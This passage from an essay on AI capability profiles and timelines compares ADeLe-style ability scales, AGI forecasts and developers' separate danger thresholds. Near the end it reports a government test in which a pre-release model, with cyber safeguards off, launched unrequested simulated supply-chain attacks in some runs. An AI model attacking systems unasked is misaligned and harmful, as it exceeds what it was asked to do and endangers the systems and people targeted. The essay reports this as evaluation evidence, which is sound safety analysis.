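The scales are less well supported. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> can answer a question at level *l*, so level 3 is for one person in a hundred and level 4 for one in a thousand. The researchers based this rule on education statistics, not on testing people with the questions. They suggest that the Sally–Anne test, in which a child has to realize that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, may be at level 4 for understanding other minds, although most children pass it by about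 the age of five. Until someone calibrates the levels, they are a poor basis for comparing machines with people.

Zhou and colleagues also call these ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. But by their rule of thumb, a tenth as many people can answer at level 2 as at level 1, and a hundredth as many at level 4 as at level 2. Both steps double the level, so doubling doesn't reduce the number of people who can answer by a fixed factor. Lewis's doubts about the distances on other capability scales apply here too.

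### A task with one unmet demand

The preprint by Zhou and colleagues contains a small example with four abilities. The names here are added for illustration:

| | Reading | Logic | Science knowledge | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The system has more than enough of three abilities but falls two levels short in logic, so it will probably fail. Comparing averages would suggest the opposite, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

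The profile also shows what would help. More knowledge of science would make no difference, while raising the system's logic to 4 would give it roughly an even chance. (This treats the demands as non-compensatory.)

A real case from the *Nature* version concerns a small DeepSeek model with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It took four benchmarks that people commonly use to test reasoning:

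| Benchmark | Score | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 90.5% | Low, about 2 for quantitative reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Moderate to high for reasoning |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | Lower for reasoning, high for scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | About 4, and sometimes 5, for reasoning |

Someone might conclude from the first score alone that the model can reason, or from the last alone that it can't. Both results are unsurprising given the model's profile. The profile also suggests that the model did badly on GPQA for a different reason, since those questions require knowledge of chemistry and biology as well as reasoning.

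### Who chose the dimensions

Somebody had to choose the abilities on each of these lists. Hendrycks and colleagues relied on psychologists who studied how people's test scores vary. Burnell and colleagues drew on research in psychology and neuroscience, and the OECD asked a group of specialists to design each scale. Zhou and colleagues adapted an earlier list of 14 abilities that researchers had designed to cover people, animals and machines. They treated two abilities as distinct if they could imagine many tasks that need a lot of one but not the other.

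The lists differ in what they include. Speed and working memory together make up a fifth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Zhou's preprint dismisses both speed and working memory as "not very insightful for AI systems".

Researchers could instead identify abilities by looking for factors in models' test scores. The ADeLe Team, in an essay urging other researchers to adopt ADeLe, objects that the results would then depend on which models exist. An ability that every current model has, or that every current model lacks, explains none of the differences between them, so no factor for it appears. For example, a factor analysis of GPT-4 and GPT-5 could not have found long-term memory storage, because both scored zero on it. The team also notes that three analyses of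 language models found one, two and three factors respectively.

This is a good reason not to rely on factor analysis alone, but it doesn't make the 18 scales correct. Burnell and colleagues expect that some parts of human cognition won't matter in machines, and that machines will have abilities people lack. A list designed in advance can easily miss those abilities.

The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of dimensions is not very important, as long as researchers then check which ones predict a model's results. In *Nature*, however, Zhou and colleagues report that neither shorter versions of their list nor two rival classifications predicted results nearly as well as the full list. Both statements could be true if any sufficiently detailed list predicts well. Then good predictions would justify having many dimensions, but not these 18 in particular.

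### Whether the abilities are separable in machines

Two abilities can be separate in three ways that are easy to confuse. People may distinguish them, tasks may require one without the other, or systems may have one without the other. Only the third would show that the abilities are separate in a machine.

Most of the evidence for ADeLe's scales is about the tasks. Across the questions, the demands on most pairs of scales had low or moderate correlations. Only two correlations were above 0.8, and both involved the scale for learning and abstraction, which correlated with logical reasoning and with critical thinking.

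Some evidence suggests that knowledge and reasoning vary separately in language models. Larger models knew more, while models trained to reason at length improved in mathematics, logic, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. Small models trained this way also improved in reasoning but had less knowledge. However, several reasoning abilities improved at once, which one would also expect if their scales partly measured the same thing.

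The human evidence behind *A Definition of AGI* may not apply to language models. In Hou's study, scores on two standard tests of working memory that are correlated in people were almost uncorrelated in language models. A model's score for "working memory" could then be an average of two unrelated skills.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They adapted ADeLe's method to 18 abilities of their own, including working memory, and had two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate the demands of about 19,500 questions. The models' ratings did not agree for attention or for prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both abilities. The demands for many of the remaining 16 rose and fell together, since hard questions tend to be hard in several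 ways, so the researchers merged these into eight.

In a simulation with 20 imaginary systems, the method recovered the pattern of strengths and weaknesses with a correlation of 0.92. But the simulation assumed that each system had eight separate abilities, so it shows that the method can find such abilities if they exist but doesn't test whether they exist.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

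A profile with questionable dimensions could still be useful if it predicts what a system will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a simple program for each model to predict which questions the model would answer correctly. The program learned from the demand ratings of other questions and whether the model had answered them correctly.

They scored the predictions by a measure called AUROC. Take one question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong. The AUROC is how often the program had given the first a higher chance of success, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. These are the averages for tasks that the program had not seen:

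| Prediction based on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.81 |
| A language model trained on the text of the questions | 0.79 |
| Averages of the words in the questions | 0.74 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 |

When the researchers held back entire benchmarks, the AUROC fell to 0.75 for the demand ratings and much further for the two methods based on text. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by only about 2 percentage points on average for new tasks and 4 for new benchmarks.

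Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports a higher accuracy, about 88%, for predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on unfamiliar tasks. This appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which comes from new questions within familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. For unfamiliar tasks, the ADeLe Team reports an AUROC of 0.851 for GPT-4o.

The comparison with a single score is easy to win. An average score gives the same prediction for every question, so it can't do better than 0.5 at telling them apart, however good it is for choosing between models. A fairer rival would also give each question a single number, such as an overall rating of difficulty. Volume alone would be another. The ADeLe Team says it roughly represents how long a task would take a person, much like METR's time horizon, and that it was very predictive. How much the other 17 scales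 add to one good measure of difficulty would tell us more than how far they beat an average score. (The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab made a closer comparison of this kind, and its four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one.)

The program uses the questions' demand ratings and the model's past results, not the model's 18 ability scores. Its success is therefore more direct evidence for the task ratings than for the model's profile. Some of its accuracy also comes from volume, atypicality and how easily a model could guess the answer, none of which is an ability.

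However, the result doesn't depend on the doubtful claim that these are ratio scales. The program sorts questions by whether a demand is above or below some level, so stretching the scales wouldn't change its predictions as long as the order stayed the same.

The 15 models were all available by early 2025, and the best of them was OpenAI's o1. Very few of the questions were at level 5 or above, and the strongest models already got a fair share of those right. To profile a model from late 2026, researchers would need much harder questions. They would probably also need more scales, since the current scales cover only text and leave out agents that use tools.

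### Similar shapes at different levels

Prunty and colleagues used their set of eight abilities to compare six AI systems for office and manual work: three versions of Google's Gemini and three smaller models from OpenAI. They also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of job. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their work from a list of 18, such as checking, coding or building rapport. For each activity, the employee designed an imaginary "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. The researchers then averaged each system's ability scores, using these points as weights.

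Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The other four systems were close together, and their order varied slightly between activities. GPT-4o mini, for example, did relatively well at building rapport. All six systems had very similar profiles. They were strong in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects.

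This partly favors a single scale. Anyone choosing among these six systems by one overall score would almost always have made the same choice. It also answers the ADeLe Team's objection that models can't have both uneven profiles and only one to three underlying abilities. If all models are uneven in the same way, one number can describe most of the differences between them, even though each is uneven compared with a person.

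The best systems led by more in some abilities than in others. On the study's logarithmic scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning and the next best system scored 2.37. The systems differed much less in knowledge and language. A single score would show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead, but not that planning was a large part of the reason.

The ranking was also stable partly because employees in the survey gave most of their points to planning, language and various kinds of memory for nearly every activity, which made the weights, and therefore the averages, similar. The range of systems helped too, because a leading model is easier to rank against small or older models than against another leading one. Because the method averages abilities, strength in one can offset weakness in another, so it could rate a system as suitable for a job that the system would fail at because a single ability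 fell short.

The shared shape is harder to interpret. These are the averages across the six systems for four of the eight abilities:

| Ability | Estimated level (logarithmic) | Correct answers on questions that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual memory | 5.59 | 59% |
| Language | 4.02 | 59% |
| Planning | 1.99 | 57% |
| Tracking unseen objects | 0.29 | 46% |

The systems did almost equally well on questions that needed language and questions that needed planning, largely because the same questions needed both. The large gap between the ability estimates comes from a statistical model that infers which demand caused each failure. The estimates also depend on the rubrics. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 in one ability is as demanding as level 4 in another, so a stricter rubric for planning would make every system look weak at it. Some of the shape that the systems' profiles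 share may therefore come from the test instead of the systems. Comparing two systems on the same ability avoids this problem, so the evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro leads in planning is stronger than the evidence that AI in general is weak at it.

The researchers present their results as a way to decide which uses of AI to try first. Employees rated how important each ability was for an activity, but not how much of it the activity required. The results can therefore suggest which system is the better candidate for a job, but not whether that system would succeed.

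## What separate dimensions change in forecasts and risk evaluation

An AI system with uneven abilities can pass the human baseline for each ability in a different year, so people can give very different dates for "human level" while agreeing about everything the system will do. Suppose a typical person scores 60 on each of three tests, and an AI system gains 10 points a year on all of them:

| | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
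|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Designing experiments | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Managing long projects | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 40 | 60 | 80 |

The system reaches human level in 2028 if that means matching people at every ability, or in 2026 if it means matching their average. But a criminal who can manage his own projects only needs help finding flaws, and he can get that help starting in 2024, when the system is still well below human level by either definition.

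The date when the average passes 60 also depends on the weights. If finding flaws gets 60% of the weight and the other two abilities get 20% each, that date is early in 2025. The 2024 and 2028 dates stay the same whatever the weights.

The level of ability at which a system becomes dangerous may not be the human level. A system that finds security flaws less reliably than a person could still do a lot of damage if a criminal can run thousands of copies, and one that finds them more reliably might do little if defenders use it first. Evaluators therefore have to work out how much of an ability is dangerous separately from how the system compares with people.

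### What each forecast requires

Forecasts of human-level AI made in 2026 range from 2027 to the 2050s, and they define it quite differently. In a survey from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Someone who held both views would give a 40% chance by 2050 and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

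The forecasting platform Metaculus has questions about two other sets of abilities. A "weakly general" system must pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on SAT mathematics and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "first general" system must pass a longer and harder Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car.

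The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, prefers narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. It also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

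| Milestone | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050, if it comes this century | April–May 2026 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | September 2027 | October 2026 |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | November 2030 | October 2026 |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Mid-2028, Daniel Kokotajlo's median | April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
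| Top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland and colleagues) | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |

The automated-coder date is probably outdated, because Kokotajlo now expects AI to be able to take over all of AI research, including the programming, in 2027.

A milestone that requires several abilities can't be reached until the last of them has been developed. Poor robot dexterity could delay Metaculus's first general system for years without affecting AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, which involves no physical work. Expensive computing could delay the Institute's milestone without affecting Metaculus's.

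The differences can even put the milestones in an odd order. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence about 28 months after a weakly general system. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the first general system. This comparison is rough, because only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the first general system, and adding medians from separate questions is not strictly valid. This order is possible if a system can be superintelligent and still unable to build a model car.

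In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd recommends replacing the term AGI with specific milestones wherever possible, and lists the AI Futures Project's as an example. One of these, artificial superintelligence, is a system whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Comparing those two gaps would require an interval scale for every task. Another milestone, the automated coder, should be easier to recognize because its definition depends on what a company would choose.

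### Disagreement about pace

The same people can give very different forecasts depending on how a question defines AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, 20 years before the date they gave for AGI.

Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, expected the eight-hour milestone in 2028, while the general public expected it in 2037. The two groups differed mostly about pace. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

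Different definitions can't explain why some forecasters expect human-level AI in 2027 and others around 2050. Top-expert-dominating AI must beat top experts, a higher standard than the 90th-percentile professional, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35 to 65% chance before 2028. The institute's median expert gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it comes this century. Other differences between the forecasts might account for several years of the gap, but probably not for most of it. The institute sets a limit on cost and requires most of its panel to agree, while Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The institute also ran its survey six months earlier.

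A modest change in the assumed pace of progress can change a forecast date substantially. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a simple model based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

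If the current uplift were 1.2, the top of the range METR found in one study, the same calculation would put the milestone in May 2029. With a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would put the same milestone in November 2027.

Tracking one person's forecasts over time also keeps the definition fixed. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after a METR report in November, according to the thezvi blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*. Changes in a group's forecast are harder to interpret because, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns, they may only reflect a change in who is forecasting. In June 2026, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was June 2028. It moved to August 2028 in July and to September 2027 in October. About 100 people joined the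 question between June and October, which may explain a little of the change.

FutureSearch compares several forecasters using a single definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. It acknowledges that this definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely. Converting forecasts to one definition can easily make disagreements about what to count look like disagreements about pace.

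### The evidence behind the 2027 dates

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed Lifland's mind. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Three months earlier, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their model.

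The most dramatic change in these forecasts depends heavily on a single index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's warning that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. The figure also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other choices of analysis.

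The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply increase its training compute faster than before. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who worry about extreme risks from AI think those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

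The forecast for a superhuman researcher also depends on an ability that the index doesn't measure directly. Lifland and colleagues call it research taste, roughly the judgment to choose experiments that prove worth running. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, while extending the productivity gains that employees report gives mid-2028. The project's August update mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, but again on tasks with verifiable answers. If taste on questions without clear answers improves more slowly, a superhuman researcher could arrive later than forecast even if the index keeps rising quickly.

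### Trends that differ by measure

Other measures of AI progress are moving at different speeds. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates that METR's 80% time horizon doubles about every 4.2 months, and finds that models are improving at the institute's own cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend. Adoption is slower. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports how many US firms told the Census Bureau they used AI when asked the same question eight months apart.

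| Measure | Recent trend |
|---|---|
| ECI | About 15 points a year since 2024 |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times its earlier pace since October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Doubles about every 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks | Above the earlier trend |
| US firms that use AI | From 18% to 22% in eight months |

Each measure can be compared with its own past and with what forecasters expected, but points, doublings and percentages of firms aren't directly comparable with each other. Adoption would take more than two years to double at its recent rate of growth.

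In October, Todd (2026) made the second comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scoring his own and other people's forecasts. The errors were very uneven. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to validate the result. Murphy and colleagues' median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040. Revenue also beat most forecasts. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, so judging them only on mathematics would make them seem far too cautious overall.

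*AI 2027* shows the same pattern within one scenario. In an earlier assessment that Second Thoughts quotes, coding uplift was 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point, revenue was 80%, and overall progress was 65%. The overall figure did not show which parts of the scenario were wrong. Revenue at the highest-earning company has since passed the prediction, reaching about $65 billion a year in September 2026 compared with a predicted $38 billion. On Lifland and colleagues' reading of METR's report, AI's effect on the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario.

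Even within software, results vary enormously with the kind of task. Naam reports that AI's 80% time horizon is about nine minutes on real tasks inside Google, and 16 minutes inside OpenAI after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates converted from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Yet Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, models would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on reasonably difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

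Part of Naam's gap comes from measuring tasks in different people's time. Experts can be up to ten times faster than the people METR times, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher ten minutes could count as more than an hour and a half on METR's scale. If the full tenfold difference applies, only a threefold or fourfold gap remains. That still matters for forecasting when AI can do research without supervision, because many research tasks are hard to specify and check.

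### When one index forecasts well

Despite these differences, a single index can forecast several trends. METR's time horizon doubles with every five ECI points, and ECI rises 15 points a year, so the horizon should double every four months, close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 4.2 months. The AI Futures Project also found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI.

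The project also made three estimates of when an automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. The estimates were so similar that Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident in them. If the important abilities all improve together, as Epoch AI's "deep" explanation predicts, separate forecasts for each would mostly add noise. A forecaster with little data may well do better with one index than with ten short, noisy trends.

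However, the agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and all three rely on a period in which everything was rising. The forecast also changed a lot three months later, despite the agreement. The project itself says that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

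A good fit also doesn't show what would happen if the abilities stopped improving together. Revenue has risen with the ECI while companies have found more uses for better models. If customers came to need reliable work over several weeks, and models mostly improved at short tasks with clear answers, the index could keep rising while revenue growth slowed. One index is therefore a reasonable starting point for forecasting things that have followed it closely, such as benchmark scores. It is a poor guide to when a particular danger will arise, because that may depend on one ability that is well ahead of the rest or well behind.

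### Thresholds for separate dangers

AI developers already evaluate the main dangers separately. OpenAI's safety framework has levels called High and Critical for each danger it tracks. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities and released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. An overall score could have shown that Astra was more capable than earlier models, but OpenAI could not have used it to decide to restrict only the cyber abilities.

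Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, drew different conclusions about different dangers. The model had reached the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the next one, which concerns novel weapons. The card found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI research.

A highly specialized model may also get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field, as Epoch AI acknowledges about its ECI. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general index leaves out, and a model can get a cybersecurity score without having taken enough other tests for a general one. Separate scores matter for safety because someone who wants to break into computers has no reason to train a model that is also good at biology.

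Separate thresholds still need good measurements. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report said the speedup had plausibly exceeded twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that after METR's own investigation, its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

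The evidence doesn't clearly place Anthropic above or below a factor of 2, since METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The answer may also depend on whether the factor covers all acceleration, which METR puts at about 1.9, or only the part due to AI, which Lifland and colleagues put at 1.7. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Until outsiders can see more of the evidence, it would be safer to treat the threshold as possibly crossed than to argue over whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1.

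Thresholds also cover only the dangers that someone thought to list, while a sharp rise in a general index can prompt evaluators to look for dangers nobody has identified yet. For example, an evaluator could repeat every domain test whenever a model gains five points on the ECI, then use the separate results to decide what to restrict.

### Abilities that combine

A model can stay below every risk threshold and still be dangerous when its abilities are combined. Suppose a developer restricts any model that succeeds in at least 40% of attempts to break into a company through flaws in its software, or in at least 40% of attempts to trick an employee into giving up a password. A model that succeeds 30% of the time at each falls below both thresholds. But an attacker needs only one method to work, so if the two attempts are independent, a model that tries both gets in 51% of the time.

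Separate thresholds can overestimate the danger when an attack needs every step to work. If the model must first trick an employee and then exploit a flaw, and succeeds at each 30% of the time, the whole attack works only 9% of the time. Separate thresholds underestimate the danger when one ability can replace another. Evaluators have to test the whole attack to know which case applies.

Weakness in one ability can also limit how useful another is. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead suggested that models' poor judgment about what is true and their failure to do what people want might hold back automated coding. If technical skill is of limited use without better judgment and a better grasp of doing what people want, further gains in it would speed up programming less than the past trend suggests. An average across abilities would hide this limit because it would still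 rise with technical skill.

Combined changes in several dimensions are especially hard to judge when a model can act on its own. A test of cyber skill measures what a model can do when asked, but not whether it would attack unasked. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, carried out an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A completed attack takes both the skill and the readiness to use it unasked, so the rise could come from either. A developer would respond to greater skill by restricting access to it, and to greater readiness by changing how the model behaves when it has a goal.

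The missing ability can also come from outside the model. A criminal may supply the plan and have the model find its flaws, as in the three-date example, or use one company's model to write convincing messages and another's to write the attack code. Neither company would find this combined ability by testing only its own model. This is a reason to test models with skilled people and ordinary tools, and to set thresholds low enough to allow for what an attacker could add.

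Anthropic's threshold for research pace avoids part of this problem because it concerns a result instead of an ability. Faster research may come from better coding, better research taste or many copies working at once, and the threshold covers their combined effect, so no one has to predict which abilities will matter. But a company can detect the result only after it has begun. Faster research also shortens the time before models reach other thresholds. OpenAI's models took about seven months to go from High to Critical in cybersecurity. If progress in that field were twice as fast, an equal advance would take three and a half months.
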